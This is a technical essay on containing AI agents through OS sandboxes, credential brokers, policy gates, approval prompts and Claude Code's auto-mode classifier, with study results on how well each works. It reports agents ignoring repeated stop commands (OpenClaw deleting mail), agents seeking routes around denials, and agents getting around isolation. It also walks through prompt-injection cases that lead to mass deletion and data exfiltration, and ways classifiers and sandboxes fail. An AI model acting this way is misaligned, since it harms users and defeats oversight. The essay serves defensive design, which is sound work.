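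These counts come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would correctly decide which actions to approve. They also limit their claim to security. A tool call can satisfy every label rule and still result from the model misreading the request, so passing the rules is not a reason to stop asking users about deletions that only they can judge.

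## Containment by the operating system

Gates and labels apply only to actions that pass through them. If the invoice assistant runs a Python script, the script can delete files without `gate_delete` receiving a record to check. Containment covers this case with limits that the operating system enforces on a process whatever the process tries to do. A sandbox is a set of such limits. A policy gate judges each proposed action, and containment still restricts the process if the gate judges wrongly or is bypassed.

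Microsoft's announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. It needs to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration. If the agent tries to edit the configuration as a shortcut, the container should block the edit, whether it originated in the model, a plugin or generated code.

A sandbox also restricts every program the contained process starts. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out that a copy of PowerShell or Python started by an agent can normally use everything the user's account can reach. In a sandbox, that copy gets the agent's narrower access. This is probably why Jing's sandbox stopped so many commands that the gate had let through.

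### The mechanisms on each system

| | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Another user ID | Another user ID | A standard account with its own session |
| File access | Mount namespaces, Landlock | Seatbelt | AppContainer, access-control lists |
| System-call filter | seccomp | Seatbelt, by type of operation | Win32k lockdown |
| Network | Network namespace and a proxy | Seatbelt and a proxy | AppContainer capabilities, firewall rules, a proxy |
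| Virtual machine | KVM | Virtualization framework | Hyper-V |

An assistant with its own account no longer has the user's ambient authority. On Windows, such an account has a different security identifier, so by default it can't open the user's profile, registry settings, encrypted secrets or logon token (Holmwood, *MXC Internals*, 2026). A separate session also gives the assistant its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), this reduces the risk of fake interface elements, injected keystrokes and leaks between sessions.

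If the assistant runs under its own account, the operating system can attribute a deletion to the assistant rather than the user. But it can't determine whose text led to the deletion, and it applies the same rights to every task the assistant runs under that account. The account also has any access the computer grants to all users. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's instructions, copied in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, agent accounts can reach folders open to all authenticated users, such as public profiles.

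On Linux, Bubblewrap can start a process in a mount namespace, which gives the process its own view of the file system. If the harness includes only Downloads and some system libraries in that view, `/home/user/Invoices` doesn't exist for the process, and a path containing `..` can't reach anything above the top of the view. The harness can make each folder read-only or read-write, but a process that can write to a folder can also delete the files in it.

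Another Linux mechanism, Landlock, and the macOS sandbox, Seatbelt, can restrict deleting files separately from writing to them. Under Landlock, though, moving a file to another folder requires the right to remove it from its original folder, so a rule against deletion also prevents the assistant from moving files to the trash. None of these mechanisms can express the rule that a file may be deleted only if an identical copy remains.

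**System-call filters.** On Linux, seccomp runs a small filter program each time a process makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number and its raw arguments. For `unlink`, the argument is the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read what is stored there, so it can block `unlink` entirely but can't allow it for some files and not others. To prevent deletion, it would also have to block `unlinkat`, `rename` and other calls that remove file names. Designers mostly use these filters to close off parts of the kernel that the process doesn't need, because a bug there might let the process escape. Windows can similarly block the system calls that handle graphics.

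The sandbox lets the process reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that the process contacts over a single local connection. The proxy forwards traffic only to destinations on an approved list.

On macOS, Seatbelt can't filter by host name. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes on Microsoft's system, reports that the system's documentation suggests putting lists of host names on a proxy for this reason. On Windows, Holmwood found firewall rules tied to the identity of one sandbox, so the rules don't affect other programs.

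A proxy that checks only host names can't distinguish a message to Dana from a message to the stranger, because both go to the same mail provider over an encrypted connection. Private data can also leak through an approved site. If anyone can sign up there, the stranger can give the assistant the key to an account and have it upload files to that account. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft domain in a broadly similar way.

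A **virtual machine** has its own kernel, whereas a process contained by the other mechanisms shares one with the rest of the computer. An attacker inside a virtual machine has to break the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, or find a connection the designer left open to reach the host computer. Microsoft plans to offer micro-VMs, small virtual machines that start quickly, for higher-risk work, and cites research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes. The developer's notes quote a claimed start-up time of about 100 milliseconds for one version, with about 100 MB of memory in use.

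A virtual machine doesn't protect a host folder that it can write to. If the assistant deletes an invoice there, the invoice disappears from the user's real disk. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents got around their isolation through shared infrastructure, so designers have to examine connected services as well as the isolation boundary.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June 2026 and made it generally available on October 7. The developer writes a policy covering files, network access and use of the screen and clipboard, and MXC translates it into whatever the operating system provides. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists four kinds of container. Process containers are the lightest. Session containers add a separate Windows account and desktop. A third kind runs Linux tools on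 Windows, and the fourth, still experimental, uses micro-VMs.

Holmwood read the source code of the June preview and traced how it starts a process container on Windows:

1. MXC registers an identity for the container, which has almost no access at first.
2. It adds the capabilities the policy allows, such as internet access. These are Windows permission labels, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.
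3. It gives the container's identity access to the listed files.
4. It creates the process in a suspended state, with a fresh set of environment variables.
5. It attaches the limits on the clipboard, desktop and input, and only then lets the process run.

Setting the limits first prevents the process from acting without them. Starting it in a fresh environment keeps it from inheriting the access tokens that developers often store in environment variables, which programs normally inherit.

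Windows versions handle the third step differently. The preview used a built-in sandbox function where one was available. Otherwise, a standard build added entries to the access-control lists of the user's real files and had to remove them afterwards, even if the program crashed. The entries for a folder with read-write access included the right to delete.

Holmwood also found a stopgap in the code for session containers, where MXC compared paths as text and dropped requests to share drive roots and certain system folders. Sharing a folder gave the agent's account access to everything below it, so sharing a drive root would have exposed nearly the whole disk. According to a comment in the code, links and abbreviated folder names could evade the comparison. Checking whether a path begins with `/home/user/Downloads/` has the same weakness.

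In June, Microsoft warned in the project's README that some generated policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It removed the warning the day before the stable release. The developer wrote in the notes that no container mechanism changed when the warning was removed, and recommended treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents. This is one developer's judgement, and Holmwood examined how the preview worked but did not test whether it could withstand an attack. The caution still seems reasonable for an assistant that reads mail from strangers, until independent researchers have attacked the stable version.

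The policy can cover a single command or the whole agent. In the June preview of MXC-based sandboxing for its Copilot coding assistant, GitHub (2026) applied the policy to shell commands that Copilot started. A sandbox of that kind doesn't restrict a deletion tool built into the harness, because the tool runs in the harness's own process.

### The Windows agent workspace

The agent workspace came first, as an experimental feature in late 2025. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes it as a contained environment with its own desktop, where the agent can work under a separate account while the user does something else. The user can watch the agent and take over. Sharing files with the agent works like sharing them with a family member who has an account on the same computer.

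Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. It also says it built the workspace on recognised security boundaries and will defend them under its usual servicing criteria. That is a firmer commitment than the one for MXC in the June README.

Microsoft first announced that agents would have access to a set of personal folders during the preview. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* reported that Microsoft later clarified that turning on the feature doesn't grant this access by default. The user now decides through the folder consent described earlier.

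Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes another arrangement, in which a coding agent runs in the user's own session. Its tool calls can run in containers, and Windows can tag its processes so that their actions can be attributed to it. This is more convenient for the programmer, but anything that runs outside the containers may still have the user's authority.

### How the defaults compare

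According to Holmwood, OpenAI's Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt and Bubblewrap. These descriptions follow OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation from late 2025, and the defaults may have changed since.

| | Reading | Writing | Deletion | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXC process container on Windows | Listed folders and some system files | Folders listed as read-write | Same folders as writing | Blocked unless the policy allows it |
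| Windows agent workspace | Folders the user shares, and those open to every account | Shared folders | Same folders as writing | The separate account alone sets no limit |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Most of the disk | The working folder | Same folder as writing | Approved domains, through a proxy |
| Codex in its workspace-write mode | Most of the disk | The workspace and temporary folders | Same folders as writing | Off |

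All four treat deletion as a kind of writing. This default is tolerable for a coding assistant because a programmer can usually recover deleted code from version control, but a Downloads folder has no such history. If a user started either coding assistant there and asked it to remove duplicates, the sandbox would let it delete all 1,240 files.

The coding assistants' broad read access makes sense for development, since compilers and libraries are scattered around the disk. But the readable files may include private keys and browser sessions, so the network limit has to prevent commands from sending them out. Codex's default is stricter here because it turns the network off, but then a command can't send Dana's summary either. Someone has to allow a connection to the mail provider or arrange for the email to be sent from somewhere else.

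### Keeping the mail credential outside

The safer choice is to put the sending somewhere else. The mail token stays with a broker, a small program outside the sandbox that performs requests on the assistant's behalf. For the invoice job, the broker would work like this:

1. The harness starts the sandbox without the token in any file or environment variable the process can read.
2. The sandboxed process passes a structured action to the broker over a local connection.
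3. The broker runs the checks in `gate_send` and builds the message itself.
4. The broker adds the token and submits the message to the mail provider.
5. The process receives the result but never the token.

An attacker who takes over everything in the sandbox can't copy the token to another computer or use it next month. If the broker offers only sending, the attacker also can't use the token to read mail or create a forwarding rule.

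The broker doesn't prevent misuse of the operations it offers. While the process is running, the attacker can use the broker to send a message, and the broker will add the real token. This makes the broker another possible confused deputy. `ssh-agent`, which holds the private keys programmers use to log in to servers, has the same problem. The keys never leave the agent, but any program that can connect to it can have it sign a login.

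A broker with narrower operations leaves less room for misuse. In one common design, the sandboxed program holds a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real credential as the request leaves. Varlock, which makes a proxy of this kind, notes that MXC doesn't broker credentials itself but can send web traffic through a local proxy. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to insert a credential, so the sandboxed program must accept the proxy's certificate.

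Placeholders are attractive because they work with existing software. But if the proxy fills in the token for any request to the mail provider, an attacker inside the sandbox can do as much with the placeholder as with the token itself, for as long as the proxy runs. The copy to the stranger's address would go through, whereas a broker that can send only to Dana would refuse it.

### Why harm remains inside the permitted area

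The limit of containment follows from what the operating system can tell apart:

1. Containment specifies which operations a process may perform on which files and destinations.
2. Deleting the wrong file in Downloads is the same operation, by the same process and in the same folder, as deleting a duplicate.
3. The invoice job requires the process to delete files in Downloads.
4. Any containment that allows the job therefore allows the wrong deletion too.

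A sandbox that gives the assistant read-write access to Downloads and no other personal folder protects the Invoices folder, as the folder grant does. But the assistant can still delete the 1,203 files in Downloads that the user wants to keep as easily as the 37 duplicates. If the stranger had written "clear out Downloads", the sandbox would not have prevented the deletion.

A designer could attack the second premise by giving the process write access only to the 37 duplicates. This takes some work on Linux and macOS, where permission to delete a file depends mainly on the folder that contains it. The duplicates must also be identified first, and any mistake in identifying them becomes part of the sandbox's rules.

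The third premise is weaker. The process doesn't need to delete anything itself if another program can do it on request. The sandbox can make Downloads read-only, with `gate_delete` running outside it as a broker for deletions. A Python script in the sandbox then can't remove a file, and the gate moves one only if an identical copy remains. The strongest reason to use the sandbox and the gate together is that the gate can make distinctions the kernel can't, and the sandbox closes the other routes to the disk, which gives the gate the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder asked for.

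The argument still applies, but more narrowly, because the permitted area is now only what the gate allows. A stranger could still influence which duplicates the assistant removes, and the summary to Dana could still be wrong. Those harms are much smaller than losing a folder, but a stronger sandbox won't prevent them, because even a micro-VM with the same folder access and brokers would permit the same mistakes.

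Files that an assistant writes inside the permitted area can also cause harm outside it later. An assistant with write access to Downloads could save a script there under an inviting name, and the user might run it the next day with their full permissions. A coding assistant could add a Git hook that runs when the programmer next commits. Both can happen even when the sandbox works correctly, because it restricts the assistant's process and not the programs the user runs later. Read-only access to Downloads would prevent the first case, and for the second, a designer can block changes to hooks and settings files inside an otherwise writable project.

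### The cost of a strict sandbox

The usual objection to strict sandboxes is that they take so much work to configure that people switch them off. Clubic notes that an agent can get stuck because its policy omits a single file or service the task needs. MXC therefore has a learning mode, which blocks and records forbidden operations, and a permissive mode, which records them but allows them. The developer's notes also describe an audit mode, which runs a trusted program without the sandbox and writes a policy from what the program uses.

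These tools save work, but they base a policy on what a program did, which may be more than it needed to do. If the recorded run includes an injected instruction, the policy may permit the injected action in later runs. The project's documentation therefore says never to use audit mode on untrusted code. Even if the invoice job ran without an injected instruction, the resulting policy would probably grant write access to all of Downloads.

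A sandbox can also fail to start. According to the documentation for Crabbox, a tool that can use MXC, an early version detected the strongest kind of file protection on standard Windows 11 images but failed to run anything with it. Crabbox now launches a harmless test sandbox instead of relying on MXC's own check.

None of this measures how often users give up, but two examples show how they could end up unprotected. In GitHub's June preview, users had to enable the sandbox in each session, so anyone who forgot ran without it. In Li's tests of Codex, a rule meant to reduce approval requests also switched off the sandbox for the commands it matched.

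The objection is strongest for coding, where a project may need compilers, package servers and a test database that nobody listed in advance. It is much weaker for the invoice job. A vendor can ship one profile with read access to a chosen folder, no direct network access and two brokers, and the user only has to pick the folder. A sandbox can also save the user effort, since the assistant doesn't have to ask for approval before each command that can't change anything important.

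If the sandbox blocks a folder the user needs and the only convenient remedy is to turn the whole sandbox off, the user can end up exposing all 84,000 files. One commenter in an online discussion of MXC, quoted in the developer's notes, asked for a sandbox that starts with minimal access and lists blocked requests on a dashboard. The user could grant them one at a time while the agent carried on with other work.

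## Approval by a person or by a classifier

A gate and a sandbox can keep the assistant out of the Invoices folder, but neither can decide whether a second scan of the same paper invoice counts as a duplicate. The gate has to refer that deletion to an approver, who may be the user or a classifier standing in for the user. An approval is valid only if it meets four conditions:

- The approver sees the action's real effect, such as which files will disappear or who will receive a message.
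- The approver understands that effect well enough to compare it with what the user wants.
- The approver can refuse, and a refusal stops the action.
- The approval covers this action and no other.

Code can guarantee the last condition by tying each approval to the action's exact content, but the others are harder to guarantee. A prompt that shows only `python3 tidy.py` fails the first condition, because the script's name doesn't show what it does. A refusal achieves little if the assistant then gets the same result with a different command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for other routes after a denial.

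### Summer Yue's inbox

An instruction in the prompt to ask before acting meets none of these conditions, because nothing outside the model enforces it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an example in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it, in a message Willison quotes, "don't action until I tell you to".

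The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she says its size triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens older parts of a long conversation so that the model can continue. Compaction removed the instruction, and OpenClaw began deleting mail in bulk. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the processes there, after OpenClaw had deleted hundreds of emails.

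Both the account and the explanation are Yue's. She also said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from OpenClaw's settings files but didn't know whether she had missed one, so compaction may not be the only cause.

If the gate's own code requires an approval for each deletion, losing part of the conversation can't remove that rule. Yue's first instruction and her later messages telling OpenClaw to stop lacked this protection because they were only text for the model to read. OpenClaw replied afterwards that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to get explicit approval before acting, but that rule is also only text for the model to read.

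### How often people catch a dangerous action

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful users would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were objectionable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

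A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat in long sessions.

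Anthropic published the experiment to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment and might well have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that refused everything would have scored 100%.

The early figure is discouraging even with those reservations, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, and showing fewer prompts would solve only part of it. Adding human review after the classifier would also have helped little. People refused only six of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

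Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded them for harm, and 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

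Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may reflect habit more than trust.

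Research on how people respond to permission prompts predates language-model assistants. *How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2010 experiment in which 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the dialog Windows displays before a program changes the system. It also cites a finding that 42% of participants had never noticed Android's permissions. Felt (2012), writing on a web-standards mailing list, disputed the claim that everyone clicks through permission prompts. In her two studies, about 18% of people looked at the permissions for a given installation and about 60% looked occasionally, although most had no idea what the permissions meant.

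### How auto mode's classifier works

Auto mode is now the starting mode of interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which checked this on November 12. Anthropic described the design in March 2026. An action passes through these steps:

1. Claude Code allows some actions without consulting the classifier. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder.
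2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter is a language model that outputs a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the same model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, Claude Code returns the reason to the main model with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
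5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the main model's tool calls. The harness removes the main model's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier of something false, such as that the user implicitly agreed earlier. It also removes tool results, since an attacker's text would arrive in them. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. When the classifier received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested.

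In the invoice job, the classifier would receive the user's request to delete duplicate invoices in Downloads. Clearing the Invoices folder goes well beyond that request, and so does sending a copy of the summary to an address the user never mentioned, so the classifier has good grounds to block both without receiving the stranger's email. When the assistant tries to delete `invoice-0412 (1).pdf`, the classifier can check that the deletion sounds like what the user requested. It can't check whether the file is a duplicate, because the comparison that established this is a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

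The first step is also riskier here than in programming. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because users can review them in version control, but the Downloads folder has no version control. If a user started Claude Code there, the assistant could overwrite an invoice without the classifier checking the edit.

Assistants that delegate work need extra checks. When one model assigns a task to another, the assignment takes the place of the user's message, so anything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the assignment before the second model starts, and on the second model's whole history of actions before it reports back.

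### Stretched consent

Anthropic's March 2026 article gives error rates for the filter alone and for the two stages together:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed, from 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

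The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls it "the honest number" and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't approved overwriting the project's shared history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to correct this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

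In the invoice job, the classifier might accept "delete the duplicate invoices" as permission to delete every invoice from last year, because the wording is similar and the folder is correct. That would violate the fourth condition, that an approval covers only one action.

*Ajar* (2026) reports a test showing that auto mode's decisions depend heavily on the user's words. The experimenters used instructions in the system prompt to make Claude Code propose particular tool calls, and recorded which ones auto mode allowed. When they put the same instructions in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call they presented. A stand-in for the user should mostly behave this way, but it becomes dangerous when a user pastes in text that somebody else wrote, because the classifier may treat a stranger's request as the user's own. Anthropic now has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets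 outside, which the classifier is meant never to approve even if the user asks.

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement from added information suggests that some earlier misses were due to missing facts rather than poor judgement.

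A user also needs to know when a classifier is making the decision. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. With the Claude chatbot's email tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. They concluded that a model sometimes reviewed actions under that setting without telling the user. Users couldn't turn off this review within the setting, and their only other options were to always allow the tool or to block it.

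### Fewer prompts

The simplest way to reduce fatigue is to ask the user for approval less often. A user can click "always allow", or set standing rules in advance for whole categories of action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" silently widens what the assistant may do. An experiment from August 2026 gives reason to doubt standing rules too, although they look more careful.

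In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the ten that a model had referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as deleting something or spending money.

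| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Approved deleting the timesheet when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 12 of 34 |
| Decided what a model referred | 10.0 | 53.9% | 16 of 44 |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 17 of 29 |

The people with their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, only 15 ran automatically. Yan's data don't show why this group approved more. Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment, and its difference from the group with the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

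Approving an action the user didn't request isn't always a mistake. Most participants in every group agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. A person who understands such an offer and accepts it has given valid consent. A third of the participants who decided on every action themselves let the assistant permanently delete a timesheet, which is harder to explain, although they had nothing real to lose.

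The model in this experiment referred every overreaching action to people, who approved 46% of them. A classifier that refers doubtful actions to the user therefore stops the overreaching ones only when the user rejects them.

### Approving a whole plan

With plan approval, the assistant describes the whole job and the user approves it once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests confirming the goal and scope before a task starts instead of relying on approval of individual actions. It also proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is encouraging, since a plan describes the work in terms the user can judge.

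When the invoice assistant proposes at the start to find and delete the duplicates, however, it hasn't yet identified them. The user approves a description, and the files the assistant later chooses may not fit it. Searching and comparing require only read access, so the assistant can do that work first, without adding a prompt, and then present a plan that lists all 37 files. The gate has to restrict deletion to the listed files, or the assistant could still delete files the user didn't approve.

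### Previews of effects

Even a careful approver may lack the information to decide correctly if they see only the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which tells a programmer's build tool to remove old output and rebuild. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

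The Caper system takes a snapshot before each command, then runs the command in a container with no network connection. It summarizes which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections the command attempted, and sends this short report to a separate approver model. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed state. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and returns the reason to the assistant.

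Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which the user asked the assistant to run a tool that contained hidden harmful code. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
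| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects to review, the approver could prevent harmful actions only by also blocking most of their harmless counterparts. Predicted effects reduced the harm but left the approver too uncertain to allow the harmless counterparts.

The researchers also tested Claude Code's auto mode with its own rules and two-stage procedure, but used other companies' models as the assistant and the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing only the approval step with Caper reduced the rate to 6.9%. These rates don't measure the classifier Anthropic provides to users, which runs on a different model. But the weakness is in the classifier's input, which doesn't include an action's effects, so a better model would still have to decide without seeing them.

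Caper works only when a program's effects stay inside the container. It can show that a script tried to contact a server, but a sent message can't be recalled, so sending has to wait until after the decision. A program may also behave differently in a test run, and Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against an attacker who knew about it. For the invoice job, the gate can easily preview the deletions because it already has the list of files and can show it before moving any. The preview of an email is the finished message with its real recipients.

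Previews also help people, within limits. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used a scenario close to the invoice job in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

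Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions, with one of four screens:

| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

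Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The effect of the final step, from the log to the consequence statement, is less certain. After adjustment, it was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps on each of these two screens. Far fewer than half of the requests real users face are harmful, so real users would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

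The better screens take 33 seconds each, so 37 separate approvals would take the user about 20 minutes, longer than many people would need to delete the duplicates themselves. A detailed screen therefore makes sense only if it covers the whole batch.

### Access through the user's own gesture

A system can grant some permissions without a separate prompt. In *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) proposed granting access through actions the user already takes in an application. For example, when a user clicks a camera button that the operating system controls, the click can give the application access to the camera. The window for opening a file can work the same way, because choosing a file both identifies it and shows that the user wants the application to have it.

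The user could drag Downloads onto the assistant's window and pick Dana from a contact list displayed by the operating system. The harness would receive a handle to that folder and Dana's verified address, with no dialog for the user to click through. This also protects against somebody using Dana's name in an email.

A gesture is good evidence of what the user wants at that moment, but an assistant does much of its work later. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that separate dialogs may be unnecessary for resources an app uses mostly in response to the user, and that background use should have its own authorisation. Dragging in a folder shows that the user wants the assistant to work there, but doesn't show which files it may delete. An assistant that can move the pointer could make the gesture itself, so the operating system has to distinguish the user's mouse input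 from input the assistant simulates.

### Two approval screens for the invoice job

Here is a poor approval screen, of a kind that is common in current products:

```
Allow this command?

  find ~/Downloads -name "*invoice*(*).pdf" -delete

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

The screen doesn't show how many files will be deleted or that the deletion is permanent. The pattern matches any invoice with brackets in its name, whether or not another copy exists, and the search also covers every folder inside Downloads. Most users couldn't work this out, and a programmer in a hurry might miss it. Choosing "Always allow" would let the assistant repeat the mistake with next month's invoices.

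A good screen might look like this:

```
You asked: "delete the duplicate invoices in Downloads
and email Dana a summary"

MOVE 37 FILES FROM DOWNLOADS TO THE TRASH
Checked: an identical copy of each file stays in Downloads.
  invoice-0412 (1).pdf      keeping  invoice-0412.pdf
  scan-march.pdf            keeping  invoice-0388.pdf
  35 more                   [Show all]
[Move 37 files]   [Choose files]   [Keep all]

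NOT CHECKED: 1 POSSIBLE DUPLICATE
The assistant's guess: scan-0398.pdf is a second scan
of invoice-0398.pdf. The files are not identical.
[Compare]   [Move to trash]   [Keep]

SEND 1 MESSAGE
To: Dana, dana@example.com (from your contacts)
Copies: none      Attachments: none
Contains: supplier, date and total from 37 invoices
[Read full message]
[Send to Dana]   [Edit]   [Don't send]
```

The design follows the principles that Hossain and colleagues propose. It repeats the user's request, names the exact action, states its combined effect and lets the user check each claim. The gate has to use its own records, not the model's description, to write every line marked as checked. The second scan appears separately because no code has established that it is a duplicate. Each decision has its own buttons, so the user can approve the deletions without sending the message.

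The user may not need to approve the 37 moves, because a rule already guarantees that an identical copy remains. People who nearly always answer yes to a question also learn to click yes out of habit. The second scan is a better use of the user's attention.

### People, classifiers and fixed rules

The case for approval by a person is strongest when the right answer depends on what the user wants. Only the user knows whether they still need the second scan, or would mind Dana seeing a particular supplier's name. But there is little evidence that people are good at catching rare, dangerous commands among many harmless ones, even before they get tired.

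Classifiers are much better suited than people to reviewing a long stream of approval requests, because fatigue doesn't affect them and they can check every action. But unlike one person's lapse, a flaw in a classifier can affect many users. A phrase that makes the classifier treat consent as broader than the user intended may work on everyone with the same version, and an attacker can look for such phrases in advance. Even if prompt injection rarely succeeds, this remains a concern for a classifier whose common errors occur without an attacker.

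Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and a user can read them. Michael and Roesner argue for deterministic enforcement partly for these reasons. They reviewed 21 research proposals and found that 12 used it, but none of those 12 both required little effort from the user and had a formally defined policy. With the commercial agents they tried, users often had to choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they could barely see or control.

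However, rules can't express much of what people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written as instructions for coding assistants. A classifier matched 16.6% of them to controls built into the software, and comparison with human labels showed that this was an overestimate. A permission rule can block a named file or command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that requires inspecting the contents of the commit.

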